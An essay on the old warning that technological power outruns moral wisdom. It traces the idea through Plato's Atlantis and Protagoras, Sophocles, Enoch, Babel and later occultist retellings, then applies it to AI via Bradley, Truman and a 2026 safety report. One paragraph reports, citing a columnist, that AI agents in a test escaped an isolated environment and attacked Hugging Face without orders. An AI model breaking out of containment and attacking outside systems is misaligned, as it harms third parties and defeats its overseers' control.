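# Warnings that technological power outruns moral wisdom, from Atlantis to artificial intelligence

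## What the warning claims

For more than two thousand years, writers have warned that a society can acquire skills it lacks the wisdom to use, and that those skills will destroy it. Readers often count Plato's story of Atlantis among the earliest examples. After 1945 the usual subject was the atomic bomb, and by 2026 popes, philosophers and heads of technology companies were applying the same warning to artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who repeat it mean that human beings are not good enough to be trusted with their tools, some that laws arrive too late, and others that nobody knows what the tools will do.

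The American general Omar Bradley gave a short and much-quoted version of the warning in his *Armistice Day Address* (1948). Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, was speaking to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November, the eve of Armistice Day. The Second World War had ended three years earlier, the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, and an American offer to put atomic energy under international inspection had failed. Most of the speech is about defence and diplomacy, but in one paragraph Bradley spoke about the human race in general and told his audience that they lived in a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants".

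That paragraph makes several complaints. The most prominent is the moral one, that people have power without conscience and have grasped the atom while rejecting the Sermon on the Mount. Bradley also said that scientific knowledge had "outstripped our capacity to control it", which would be a problem even if people were decent. And he described man as "stumbling blindly" while toying with the secrets of life and death. A reader today can easily take this as a separate complaint about ignorance, but Bradley may not have meant it as one, since the darkness he had in mind was spiritual.

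A speaker doesn't need to sort this out, but it matters when someone asks what to do. A few lines earlier, Bradley had proposed worldwide inspection to deal with the bomb, and he thought it well worth giving up secrecy and "medieval sovereignty" to get inspection. Inspection addresses the complaint about control, but it would not make people kinder.

He was also unclear about whose immaturity he feared. He said humanity risked being trapped by "its moral adolescents", which sounds like a minority endangering the rest, but a few sentences later he described the whole world as infants. The difference matters because guarding against a few people's failings requires different precautions from guarding against everyone's.

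President Harry Truman expressed a similar worry before Bradley did. On 16 July 1945 he drove through the ruins of Berlin and listed in his diary the fallen cities and conquerors that came to mind, including Atlantis. He added that he feared "machines are ahead of morals by some centuries". The diary was misfiled for more than thirty years before American Heritage printed it in *Truman At Potsdam*. The entry is dated the day of the first nuclear test, and *AI's dangerous rush is already raising alarms*, a newspaper column by Cho that applies the line to AI, presents it as a warning about nuclear weapons. But Truman did not mention the bomb that day. He was responding to what ordinary bombs and guns had done to a city whose people, as he put it, had backed a man with no morals.

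### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the warning runs as follows.

1. Technological power is growing.
2. Moral wisdom grows more slowly, or not at all.
3. Power without matching wisdom ends in ruin.
4. AI is such a power.

The conclusion is that a society must slow the growth of its technological power, become morally wiser, or expect ruin. Bradley made the same argument in his speech, but about the atomic bomb rather than AI.

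Technological power here means what a society can do to nature, other people and itself with its tools and techniques. Moral wisdom is the ability to choose good ends, foresee consequences and hold back when that is right. A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. In the same diary entry, Truman regretted that the human animal cannot "put his moral thinking into practice", which describes people who may know well what is good but fail to hold back.

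Premise 2 cannot literally describe a race, because power and wisdom have no common unit. Truman's "centuries" were a guess at how long morals would need to catch up. On a more careful reading, each level of power requires some amount of wisdom to be used safely, and the gap is how far the society's wisdom falls short of that amount. Growth rates then matter less than they first seem to. One invention can suddenly raise the requirement, so that wisdom falls short even if it is improving quickly. When new inventions don't raise the requirement, as with better washing machines, wisdom can stand still for decades without harm.

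### Three gaps

The wisdom gap is the claimed distance between technological power and the moral wisdom needed to use it well. People often use the same term for two related problems. A governance gap is a lack of laws, institutions and agreements able to direct a technology, whatever the morals of individuals. An understanding gap exists when makers or users cannot foresee, imagine or explain what their technology does. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone.

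Suppose a road has a speed limit, the police enforce it, and every driver knows how far a car travels before it stops. A man who is late for dinner drives at twice the limit anyway. This is a wisdom gap, because the rules and the knowledge are in place and he lacks only the willingness to hold back.

If every driver were patient, considerate and just as well informed, but the town had no rule about who goes first at the crossroads, two drivers could each take the other's pause for an invitation and collide. A painted line showing who gives way would close this governance gap, but no improvement in the drivers' characters would.

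The town could also have good rules and good drivers, but use a fuel whose vapour slowly harms the children who live along the road, and no chemist has yet discovered the harm. It continues even though everyone obeys the law and means well. The gap in this case is in understanding, and the town needs research to close it.

Wisdom and understanding overlap, because foresight is part of moral wisdom. Roughly, failing to foresee a harm shows a lack of wisdom if more care would have revealed the danger, and a lack of understanding if it would not. A driver who never asks whether his brakes work is unwise, while one whose brakes have a fault that no inspection could find is merely ignorant.

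The biologist Edward O. Wilson described two of the gaps when he said that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology". David Kyler opened his newspaper article *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* (2026) with Wilson's line. His remedy addresses only the institutions. He wants governments to follow the precautionary principle, which requires whoever proposes a possibly harmful activity to show that it is safe.

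Specialists in AI safety tend to describe the problem without much reference to morals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed. Even legislators of perfect character would face this choice, because the governance gap comes from an understanding gap. When the review came out, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge, according to AAP's *2026 International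 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

### Three things the warning is often taken for

Both critics and admirers confuse the warning with dislike of technology, and one word in Bradley's speech shows how easily that happens. The text of the speech has "many men of science; too few men of God". The Spectator (1948), reprinting the passage in London three weeks later, printed "too many men of science", which makes Bradley seem to want fewer scientists. Without that first "too", he isn't objecting to their number, which fits the rest of the speech, where he praised the American offer to share atomic energy for "the peaceful welfare of mankind". Today in Science History's *Omar Nelson Bradley Quotes*, which cites his collected writings of 1967, also has "many". Some later copies, including American Minute's *Omar Nelson Bradley*, add a sentence that isn't in the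 speech, in which our technological servant may prove to be our executioner.

The same confusion appears in arguments about AI. George Pitcher, in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), calls the alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" (end-of-the-world panic and hostility to machines). That no doubt describes some people, but a person can accept all four premises and want AI slowed precisely because they badly want it for medicine or science. Pitcher argues more convincingly that people in the industry gain attention and investment by announcing that their product may kill everyone. This is a good reason to discount their testimony about how powerful AI is, but it does not affect the first three premises.

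Premise 2 can be true even of a society in which people treat one another better every decade, so the warning does not depend on a claim that morals are declining. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* (2020), says only that wisdom has grown "falteringly, if at all". Bradley's images of infants and adolescents imply immaturity rather than decline, although his remark about rejecting the Sermon on the Mount suggests that something has been lost. Examples of moral progress therefore do not refute the premise unless a critic also shows that the progress was fast enough.

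Finally, the warning can be confused with worry about a single misuse. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which arise when AI changes how people behave or how organisations and societies work. A swindler who writes his letters with AI is a case of malicious use for the police to handle, and a society can have many swindlers and still be wise enough for its tools. The warning concerns a general condition in which one harm follows another because the society cannot direct what it has made, even if nobody intends harm. The distinction weakens when a tool is powerful enough for one misuse to ruin the society.

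### What each premise depends on

Premise 1, that technological power is growing, is the least disputed. Recent growth in AI has been steep. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They called the abilities "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some apparently simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. They considered a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible in the years to 2030. The warning would still apply if progress plateaued, because a society can already have more power than it can manage.

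Premise 2, that moral wisdom falls behind, is a historical claim, so it has to be tested against how morals, laws and customs have responded to new techniques. Religious teaching is also relevant, mainly because it describes more fully what the missing wisdom would consist of.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3, the step from unmatched power to ruin. It is hard to believe as a law without exceptions, because if Bradley was right about his contemporaries, they should not have got through the following decades without the third world war he feared. It is more plausible as a claim about risk, but also harder to check, since a lucky escape and a safe situation look alike afterwards. Past collapses are evidence for the premise if technology caused them, but the stories of Atlantis, Babel and Prometheus are not, though they may express it. Estimates of humanity's chances of survival are attempts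 to measure the risk, while arguments that a few careless or malicious people could cause ruin address whose wisdom has to match the power.

This report uses four terms to discuss premise 4, that AI is such a power. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the purposes its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

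In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment supposedly cut off from the internet. By Cho's account, the agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents were still working on the tasks they had been set. The older form of the warning assumes that a tool does what somebody wants, so the outcome depends on the wisdom of the person using it. That assumption is no longer safe with agents, so testing premise 4 now includes asking whether makers can foresee, understand and correct what they have built.

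Writers usually support this premise by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, notes that experts and officials regularly liken the birth of nuclear weapons to the possible arrival of an AI that surpasses people in every field of thought. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in November 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, looks to the nuclear age for lessons about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). *Out Of Control* (2026), an opinion piece in the Orlando Sentinel, argues that by most measures governments are doing less about AI than they once did about nuclear arms.

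The comparison with atomic bombs is a fair reminder that a technology can threaten everybody, but it is a weaker guide to what people would lose through restraint. A few governments held atomic bombs, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, some of them in hospitals and laboratories. Slowing AI means giving up or postponing benefits that a halt in bomb-making did not put at risk.

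The conclusion is that we can slow the power, raise the wisdom or expect ruin. These are the only options if "wisdom" includes laws and knowledge. A traffic light makes a crossroads safer without making drivers any wiser, and Bradley's inspectors were meant to do something similar for the bomb. If wisdom means only personal virtue, the argument leaves out such safeguards, which may be the most practical way to avoid ruin.

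The Spectator's columnist had no objection to Bradley's diagnosis, although he had heard it before, "perhaps rather often". Bradley's answer was democracy and other people's might be Christianity, he wrote, but how was anyone to make democrats or Christians out of totalitarians? *Technologists and Ethicists*, in Philosophy Now, makes a similar complaint about present-day prophets of technology, who tell everyone to think harder and "practice better ethics" and say nothing more. Whether a society can slow a technology or make itself wiser on purpose is a question of fact, and the best evidence comes from past attempts.

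## Atlantis: Plato's story and its later versions

Plato told the story of Atlantis in two dialogues, the *Timaeus* and the *Critias*, written in the fourth century BC. No earlier mention of the island survives. In his account, Atlantis is a brilliant civilisation whose inventions work well, and the island sinks in an earthquake. In the popular version, the civilisation destroys itself with its own inventions.

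Socrates' companion Critias tells the story in reply to a request. Socrates described an ideal city the day before and now wants to see it in action against other cities. Critias says the Athenian statesman Solon brought the tale home from Egypt. In the tale, Athens nine thousand years earlier was very like Socrates' city and defeated an empire that invaded from an island in the Atlantic.

### What the Atlanteans built, and how they declined

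In Plato's *Critias*, the first engineer on Atlantis is the god Poseidon. He loved a mortal woman, Cleito, and enclosed her hill in alternating rings of land and sea, "turned as with a lathe", so that no man could reach it. Their ten sons, five pairs of twins, became the island's kings. Later generations bridged the rings and cut a canal to the sea, three hundred feet wide, a hundred feet deep and fifty stades long (nearly six miles, based on a note to the translation in the online library Perseus that gives the stade as about 600 feet). As they quarried stone for their walls, they hollowed out docks with roofs of solid rock. They coated one wall with brass, the next with tin and the innermost with orichalcum, a sparkling metal that scholars find hard to identify and that the Atlanteans valued above everything except gold.

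The Atlanteans had hot and cold baths, with separate ones for horses. A ditch more than a thousand miles long ran around the great plain. It collected the mountain streams, and canals leading from it carried timber to the city and watered a second harvest each year. Critias admits that the ditch is hard to believe and says he can only repeat what he heard. The plain's sixty thousand districts supplied ten thousand chariots, as well as crews for twelve hundred ships.

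Plato also gave the Atlanteans laws. The ten kings met alternately every fifth and every sixth year at a pillar inscribed with Poseidon's commands, where they sacrificed a bull and judged one another's offences. They were never to fight each other, and no king could put a kinsman to death unless a majority of the ten agreed. But each king had absolute power over his own subjects, and none of the laws that Critias describes protected foreigners or stopped the ten from jointly attacking another people.

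For many generations the kings were gentle and wise, and they thought of their gold as a burden. Then the "divine portion" they had inherited from Poseidon faded because it had mixed too often with mortal stock. They became "unable to bear their fortune" and grew greedy for wealth and power. Plato did not blame the canals or the docks for this. In his story the wisdom gap opened because the Atlanteans, who already had power, lost their wisdom, whereas General Bradley thought that power had advanced rapidly while morals stayed in their infancy.

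Zeus saw that "an honourable race was in a woeful plight" and decided to punish the Atlanteans so that they might improve. He called the gods together, and the dialogue breaks off in the middle of the sentence that introduces his speech. Pierre Vidal-Naquet, a French historian who studied the story for half a century, believed that Plato always meant to stop there. Other scholars think he never finished it. Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator of the *Critias*, suggested that accident, old age or the difficulty of the design might have stopped Plato, but concluded that nobody could tell.

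### The sinking

Plato describes the end of Atlantis in the *Timaeus*, where an Egyptian priest tells Solon about the war. Athens fought on alone after its allies had dropped out, beat the invaders and freed everyone on its side of the Strait of Gibraltar. Violent earthquakes and floods came "afterwards". Within a single day and night, the earth swallowed the whole Athenian army and Atlantis disappeared into the sea. The translation on Perseids, another online library, has "at a later time", so the disaster was not part of the fighting. The priest had already told Solon that fires and floods destroy much of mankind at long intervals, in the ordinary course of nature.

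In what survives, Plato never connects the earthquake with Zeus's council, though readers naturally do and he may have planned to. The two fit together badly. Zeus wanted the Atlanteans to improve, but the disaster drowned them. It also destroyed the Athenian army that had just liberated Atlantis's victims, which a punishment for Atlantis should have spared. According to Critias, the floods also washed so much soil off the country around Athens that only "the bones of the wasted body" remained.

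So no machine causes the ruin, and greed may not cause it either. Greed did lead the Atlanteans into a war that they lost. Jowett thought Plato wanted to show that a state like the ideal Athens was invincible, however many opponents it faced. The war gives some support to premise 3, the step from unmatched power to ruin, since the stronger side attacked because it had lost its wisdom and was beaten because its opponents had kept theirs.

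The Athenians in Plato's story had technology too. Their founding gods were Athena and Hephaestus, the god of smiths. The two shared what Jowett translated as "the love of philosophy and art", and the Greek word for art also covers craft. Craftsmen lived on the slopes below the Acropolis, and the warriors lived at the top, around the temple of the two gods. The Athenians differed from the Atlanteans mainly in wanting less. They used no gold or silver, and they kept the number of men and women of fighting age at about twenty thousand. They built modest houses and handed them down unaltered to their grandchildren, whereas every king of Atlantis tried to outdo the palace his predecessor left him.

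Plato's Athenians knew when they had enough, and this contrast with Atlantis is the story's best support for a reading about technology. But the Athenians limited luxury and growth, and Plato never mentions a tool or technique that they gave up because it was dangerous.

### What classicists take the story to be about

Christopher Gill, who has edited and translated Plato's text, told Liverpool University Press in *The 'truth' behind Atlantis* (2018) that it is "a tale of two cities" with a political meaning. Athens is the ideal state of Plato's *Republic* placed in the distant past, Atlantis is its opposite, and the important differences are in how each city is organised. Gill also pointed out that people often forget that Atlantis loses to Athens. He said the island people search for "absolutely isn't there".

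Vidal-Naquet's reading was more pointed. According to Lynn LiDonnici's review of his book *The Atlantis Story* (2008), he thought the main comparison was between an idealised early Athens and the imperialistic Athens of Plato's own century. Plato had grown up during the long war in which Athens lost its naval empire, so a story in which a frugal, land-based Athens defeats a rich sea power would have had an obvious target in imperial Athens. James Davidson, reviewing the same book in the London Review of Books, wrote that Vidal-Naquet thought Atlantis also stood for Persia.

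Gill finds this reading too narrowly Athenian. He argues that Plato was interested in more abstract questions, such as the difference between a unified city and a divided one. Carol Atack, in her review of Gill's *Plato's Atlantis Story. Text, Translation and Commentary* (2018), replies that the two readings are compatible, because Plato's complaint against Athenian democracy was that it put a divided multitude in charge.

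To a Greek reader, the engineering of Atlantis would have been a sign of a certain kind of rule, though nobody in this dispute treats it as the cause of the trouble. In his commentary, Gill compares the ringed city with Ecbatana and Babylon as Herodotus described them, and with the Athenian port of Piraeus. Atack adds that in Herodotus, Deioces built at Ecbatana while he was making himself king of the Medes. A Greek reader would therefore have associated the walls and harbours of Atlantis with eastern kings and a naval empire. Vidal-Naquet came nearest to a technological reading when he remarked that Plato had invented science fiction, but he was commenting on the story's genre.

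It is also unclear how serious Plato was. Critias insists his tale is true, but Gill thinks it looks suspiciously like a philosophical fable. Plato has Critias praise ancient virtue, though the name would have reminded Athenians of a relative of Plato's who had been one of the Thirty Tyrants, the brutal regime that ruled the city after its defeat.

### Bacon and Donnelly

For a long time, people who cited Atlantis were interested in the flood. LiDonnici reports that the early Christian writers Tertullian and Arnobius used it as an example of a catastrophe that had natural causes, so nobody could blame the Christians for it. After Columbus, Spanish writers identified the island with America, which supported Spain's claim to rule there, and a Swedish scholar identified it with Sweden.

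In *New Atlantis*, an unfinished utopia by the English philosopher Francis Bacon published in 1627, the inventors are the people who survive. The old Atlantis is America, which a flood ruins within a century of its kings sending fleets to conquer other lands. European sailors later discover Bensalem, a pious, orderly and peaceful island in the Pacific. Fellows of its college, Salomon's House, study nature to increase human power over it. They can fly to some extent, and they have boats that travel underwater and weapons more violent than any in Europe.

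The fellows hold consultations about which of their discoveries to publish. They swear an oath to conceal the rest, and there are some that they do not reveal even to the state. This is an early and quite specific proposal for closing a governance gap, in which the people who understand an invention decide whether anybody else may have it. Bacon did not explain who would check the fellows. His arrangement is only as safe as they are wise, and the warning is a doubt about exactly that. (The investor Peter Thiel has used the book in his own warnings about the Antichrist.)

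Jules Verne came closer to the modern version in *The Begum's Millions* (1879), a novel about a city of weapons factories that plans to annihilate a peaceful neighbour. Vidal-Naquet recognised Plato's Athens and Atlantis in the two cities. The plan fails, as Atlantis's invasion does in Plato.

In 1882 Ignatius Donnelly, a former American congressman, published *Atlantis: The Antediluvian World*, the most influential of the books that treat the island as real. Donnelly argued that Plato had written history and that human beings first rose from barbarism on Atlantis. He credited the Atlanteans with the bronze tools of prehistoric Europe and with the first ironworking. This made them the great inventors of the ancient world, which Plato had not done, but Donnelly attributed the island's destruction to a natural catastrophe rather than to their inventions.

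### Sorcerers, airships and a crystal

The Theosophists, members of a spiritual movement that Helena Blavatsky helped to found in New York in 1875, held humans responsible for the sinking of Atlantis. In *The Secret Doctrine* (1888), Blavatsky described the Atlanteans as the fourth of seven "root races" of humanity. She wrote that they knew how to build flying vehicles and that many of them had turned to sorcery.

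W. Scott-Elliot gave a detailed account of Atlantis in *The Story of Atlantis and the Lost Lemuria*. The Atlantis part first appeared in 1896 with a preface by A. P. Sinnett, who said the information came from "astral clairvoyance", the ability to read the past directly from the memory of Nature. Sinnett expected materialistic readers to mistake the book for a work of imagination.

Scott-Elliot's Atlantis had a golden age of about 100,000 years under wise emperors, with no real poverty. Then its people began to use their powers, which came partly from psychic gifts and partly from science, against their enemies and to enrich themselves. Scott-Elliot defined sorcery as "the desecration of this knowledge and its use for selfish ends", which is very close to the moral form of the modern warning. The sorcerers set up a rival emperor and drove out the rightful one. Some 50,000 years later, in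 the first of four great catastrophes, the sea swept over their capital and killed millions.

He also described failures of government. Rulers who had once supervised the farming of their provinces left the work to subordinates. Clairvoyant officials had once judged each child's abilities and chosen an occupation to match, but they delegated this task to people without the gift, and many children were tied for life to work they disliked. The ruling families reserved the advanced colleges, and "the higher knowledge which gave so much power", for their own children.

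The airships appear in a different chapter of the book and play a smaller part in the story than one might expect. They were private vehicles for the rich, and most carried between two and eight people. They flew at up to a hundred miles an hour but could not cross hills much higher than a thousand feet. After the golden age ended, the Atlanteans built flying warships that held as many as a hundred men, and used bombs whose poisonous gas could kill a whole company of soldiers. Scott-Elliot places these weapons after the moral decline, and they cause neither the decline nor the sinking of the continent. He calls the catastrophe a "retribution" for sorcery and does not explain how selfishness could physically cause it.

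Although Scott-Elliot's account was supposed to come from clairvoyance, its machinery drew on a novel and on technology that newspapers of the 1890s were promising for the near future. The early airships ran on personal "vril", a word he acknowledged taking from *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by Edward Bulwer-Lytton. He compared the later engines with the work of two contemporaries, Hiram Maxim and John Keely. Maxim had built a steam-driven flying machine that briefly left its rails in 1894. Keely claimed to have tapped a new force in the ether, but investigators concluded after his death in 1898 that he had been a fraud.

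The book also makes racist claims, ranking the peoples of the world by their supposed descent from the Atlantean races and calling some living groups "degraded remnants". Nazi writers later used Atlantis in racial theories of their own.

Rudolf Steiner, an Austrian who led the German Theosophists before founding his own movement, referred his readers to Scott-Elliot in a series of essays that began in 1904. His Atlanteans drew energy from growing seeds, as modern people draw it from coal, and used it to drive vehicles that floated just above the ground. In *Occult Science* (1910) he went further than Scott-Elliot, writing that the Atlanteans misused the forces of growth and reproduction and so released destructive powers in air and water that gradually destroyed their land. Unlike in the earlier versions, human misuse of a natural force does the damage directly, though the force is still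 more like magic than machinery.

Edgar Cayce (1877–1945), an American, is the first of these writers to attribute the destruction of Atlantis to a machine. According to *Notes on Plato's Timaeus and Critias*, he called himself a "psychic diagnostician" and put himself into a hypnotic trance to diagnose illnesses and heal people. He spoke about Atlantis in hundreds of these sessions. In a 1933 session, he described a great crystal that collected energy and supplied it to craft in the air and under the sea. He said its operators set it too high, and the land broke up into islands.

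In the 1933 session, Cayce said that the crystal's fatal setting was unintentional, so the disaster in that account came from operators who did not understand their equipment. People often remember the crystal as a case of wicked misuse, and he did speak elsewhere of a selfish faction that turned such powers to destructive ends.

### Atlantis as a warning about AI

Spiritual writers now apply the Atlantis story to AI, as an example of a civilisation destroyed by its own inventions. That version of the story appears in Steiner and Cayce but not in Plato, so writers who present it as a lesson from antiquity overstate its age by more than two thousand years.

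The lesson for AI also depends on which version is used. Plato's kings had advanced works and good laws, and went wrong when they began to care too much about wealth. Someone who applies this to AI should worry about the character and incentives of its owners, and should not expect much from agreements that bind those owners only in their dealings with each other. In Scott-Elliot's version, the ruling families kept the most powerful knowledge to themselves, so the concern is who has access. Cayce's crystal, at least in the 1933 session, is a case of the understanding gap. It resembles the Hugging Face attack, which nobody had ordered, more closely than anything in Plato does. A society with Cayce's problem needs better engineers and more testing, which it could have without becoming less greedy.

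None of the versions can support premise 3, because the author of a fable decides how it ends. The ending shows only what the author believed or wanted readers to feel. Bacon's *New Atlantis* uses many of the same elements but has the opposite ending. Its islanders have flying machines, submarines, terrible weapons and secret knowledge, and they flourish. If Scott-Elliot's book counted in favour of the premise, *New Atlantis* would have to count against it.

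Davidson allows that the Atlantis legend may contain a little real experience, which a defender of the story might give as the reason people preserved it. He would be surprised, but he thinks it possible that Egyptians recorded the great volcanic eruption on Santorini, or that Plato had in mind Helike, a Greek city that sank after an earthquake in 373 BC. Both were natural disasters, not results of technology.

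The case for a real, technically advanced Atlantis is weak. Scott-Elliot took the long ridge that survey ships had found on the Atlantic floor for the remains of the lost continent. Geologists have since established that the ridge is young rock, formed where the sea floor is pulling apart. In 2000, scientists exploring part of the ridge found a field of white towers and named it the Lost City. The towers were hot-water vents inhabited by tiny transparent animals, and there was no trace of people.

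A fable can make a premise easier to understand, and Plato's does this better than the later versions with airships. In his account, the decline of the Atlanteans was hard to see from outside. People who could not recognise true happiness thought them "glorious and blessed at the very time when they were full of avarice". Their harbours were full and their army was enormous, so an observer who counted ships and harvests would have concluded that all was well. Similarly, AI revenue, user numbers and scores on ability tests would look just as good in a society that was losing the wisdom to manage its machines as in one that was not.

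## Babel, Prometheus and other ancient stories about skill and ruin

Plato's *Protagoras* contains a story about skill and wisdom that is closer to the modern warning than his story of Atlantis. In the dialogue, a celebrated teacher explains how human beings nearly died out even though they had fire and every useful craft. Something like the warning also appears in four other ancient texts: Sophocles' *Antigone*, the Jewish *Book of Enoch*, the story of Babel in Genesis, and the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. But the five texts differ on what is to blame.

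### Fire without justice

Protagoras claims to make men good citizens, and he tells his story because Socrates doubts that this can be done. Socrates notes that when the Athenian Assembly discusses a building, it listens only to builders and shouts down everyone else, however rich or handsome. When it discusses how to govern the city, a shoemaker may speak as freely as a sea-captain, and nobody asks who taught him. Socrates infers that the Athenians don't believe civic virtue can be taught. He adds that even the statesman Pericles, who hired excellent teachers for his sons in other subjects, could not pass on his own political wisdom.

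Protagoras answers with a fable, which he thinks will be more agreeable than an argument. The gods have made the animals and tell two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip them. Epimetheus asks to hand out the gifts himself and let his brother check the result. He gives small animals wings or burrows and protects others by their size. He makes prey breed faster than predators so that no species dies out. But he uses everything up before he gets to human beings, who are left "naked, unshod, unbedded, unarmed".

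Prometheus slips into the workshop that Athena and Hephaestus share and steals fire and the practical arts. He can't steal civic wisdom, the art of living together, because Zeus keeps it in a citadel with fearsome guards. With the stolen skills, people learn to speak, and they invent houses, clothes, beds and farming. But they live apart, and wild beasts kill them because they lack the civic art, which includes the art of war. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another, scatter and begin to perish again.

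Zeus, afraid of losing the whole human race, sends Hermes down with two gifts. The translation on Perseus calls them "respect and right", while *Political, All Too Political* (2022), an article in the journal Polis, has "shame" and "justice". Hermes asks whether to give them to only a few people, like the crafts, since one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus tells him to give everyone a share, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have them. He adds a law that anyone incapable of sharing in them must die.

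This fable is closer than the Atlantis story to premise 2, that moral wisdom falls behind technological power. The Atlanteans had wisdom and lost it, whereas the people in the fable get their crafts first and have no civic virtue until Zeus intervenes. Socrates' doubt suggests why wisdom might lag. If builders can train other builders but good citizens cannot teach others to be good, skill will accumulate over the generations while each generation has to learn virtue from scratch. According to *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules*, an article on Protagoras' speech, Socrates raises the same doubt in another dialogue, the *Meno*.

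The fable gives less support to premise 3, the step from unmatched power to ruin. Nobody in it is killed with a tool, and weapons are not among the inventions that Protagoras lists. Wild animals kill people at first, and presumably kill them again after the cities break up. Without fire and clothing, people would have died sooner. The fable illustrates that skill alone does not keep people alive, which is a weaker claim than that skill without virtue destroys them. Zeus's gifts also make human beings more powerful, since people who can trust each other can fight together.

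Zeus is content to leave medicine to a few people, but he wants everyone to have justice, the missing virtue, and will not leave it to a few, however wise they are. His law shows that he still expects some people to fail. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, by contrast, a small college of experts decides which inventions the public may have.

After the fable, Protagoras says that virtue is not "natural or spontaneous" and that people acquire it through teaching and careful preparation. He argues that we pity a man for being ugly or weak but reproach and punish him for being unjust, which would be pointless if he could not have learned better. Protagoras taught virtue for a living, so he had an interest in this conclusion. If he is right, however, a society could give everyone a share of justice without a god's help, through upbringing, schools and courts, although the fable is not evidence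 of how well that would work.

### Clever people and rebel angels

In Sophocles' tragedy *Antigone*, from about 441 BC, the chorus sings an ode to many of the same skills. Richard Jebb's translation on Perseus begins, "Wonders are many, and none is more wonderful than man". The Greek adjective, *deinos*, can also mean "terrible", and the version on the quotation site WIST uses both "wonders" and "terrors". The chorus says that humans sail through winter storms, wear away the earth with their ploughs, net birds and fish, and have found cures for baffling diseases, but cannot escape death.

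The chorus then says that this resourceful creature "moves now to evil, now to good". His city prospers when he honours the laws of the land and the justice of the gods, and the chorus wants no rash man in its homes. But it also says that human beings have taught themselves the disposition that "give[s] order to a city", which the people in Protagoras' fable lacked. So civic virtue does not lag behind craft here, and the fault lies with an individual who has the skills and knows the rules but ignores them.

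The chorus wants people to obey the law and to banish those who won't. As soon as the ode ends, a guard leads in Antigone, who has buried her brother against the king's orders because she believes the gods require it. The chorus's advice to honour both the laws of the land and the justice of the gods is no help here, because the two conflict. Her offence also took little skill, since she buried him by covering his body with dust.

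The *Book of Enoch*, translated from the Ethiopic by Charles (1912), is a Jewish collection whose oldest parts date from about the third century BC. It tells how rebel angels came down to earth before the Flood, and *Enoch 8* lists what they taught. Azazel showed men how to work metal and make swords, knives, shields and breastplates. He also taught them about bracelets, eye make-up, precious stones and dyes. Other angels taught enchantments, astrology, and how to read the clouds and the course of the moon. People became godless and corrupt, and as they perished they cried out to heaven.

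Azazel's lessons cover eye make-up as well as swords, and the first sin mentioned after them is fornication. The author doesn't attribute the killing to the swords either. In the chapter before, the angels' giant children devour people. This makes the story hard to read as a very early protest against the arms trade, despite the swords.

Intertextual Bible, a site that compares related scriptures, describes these skills as forbidden knowledge, which seems right. The author doesn't suggest that wiser people could have used metalwork safely, or that people might have been given it later. The angels had no right to teach it. The source of the knowledge also seems to matter more than its content, because in another part of the collection an obedient angel, Uriel, teaches Enoch the movements of the sun and moon. Prometheus was also a thief and stood trial for it, but in Plato's version his theft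 kept the human race alive.

### What was wrong at Babel

The story of Babel in Genesis 11 takes up nine verses. Everyone on earth speaks the same language. They settle on a plain in Shinar, the biblical name for Babylonia, where they bake bricks to use instead of stone and use bitumen as mortar. They plan a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens", to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God comes down to look and says that they are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". He confuses their speech and scatters them, and they stop building the city, but nobody dies and the tower does not fall.

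Genesis never explains what the builders of Babel did wrong, as a contributor to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, points out. Most readers have assumed it was pride. In *Jubilees*, an early Jewish retelling, the builders mean to climb the tower into heaven, and in another, *3 Baruch*, they want to pierce heaven. Genesis mentions no attack on heaven. Its best evidence for pride is the builders' wish to "make a name", and even that is doubtful, since King David later makes a name for himself and God does not punish him.

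Middleton (2012), in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, replies that it matters how someone gets a name. David won his by conquering his neighbours, while God promised to make Abram's name great so that other nations would be blessed. But Middleton, a biblical scholar, doesn't think the builders were storming heaven either. He once thought the tower was a fortress, but another scholar, John Walton, persuaded him that it was a ziggurat, a stepped tower beside a Mesopotamian temple. The Babylonians built ziggurats for gods to come down rather than for people to go up. On this view, the tower gave a human city the appearance of divine approval. The verse in which God comes down just to see the tower may be a joke.

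A second reading focuses on the builders' fear of being scattered. God had told the first humans, and then Noah's family, to fill the earth, but the people at Babel wanted to stay where they were. In the first century AD, the Jewish historian Josephus took this as disobedience. In this reading, the builders are timid rather than proud, and the scattering is less of a punishment because it puts them back on the course God had set. Walton objects in Christianity Today that families naturally resist separation and that wanting a legacy is not wrong. The medieval commentator Ibn Ezra thought the builders didn't know of any command to spread out, according to AlHaTorah's *Deconstructing Migdal Bavel*, a survey of Jewish interpretations.

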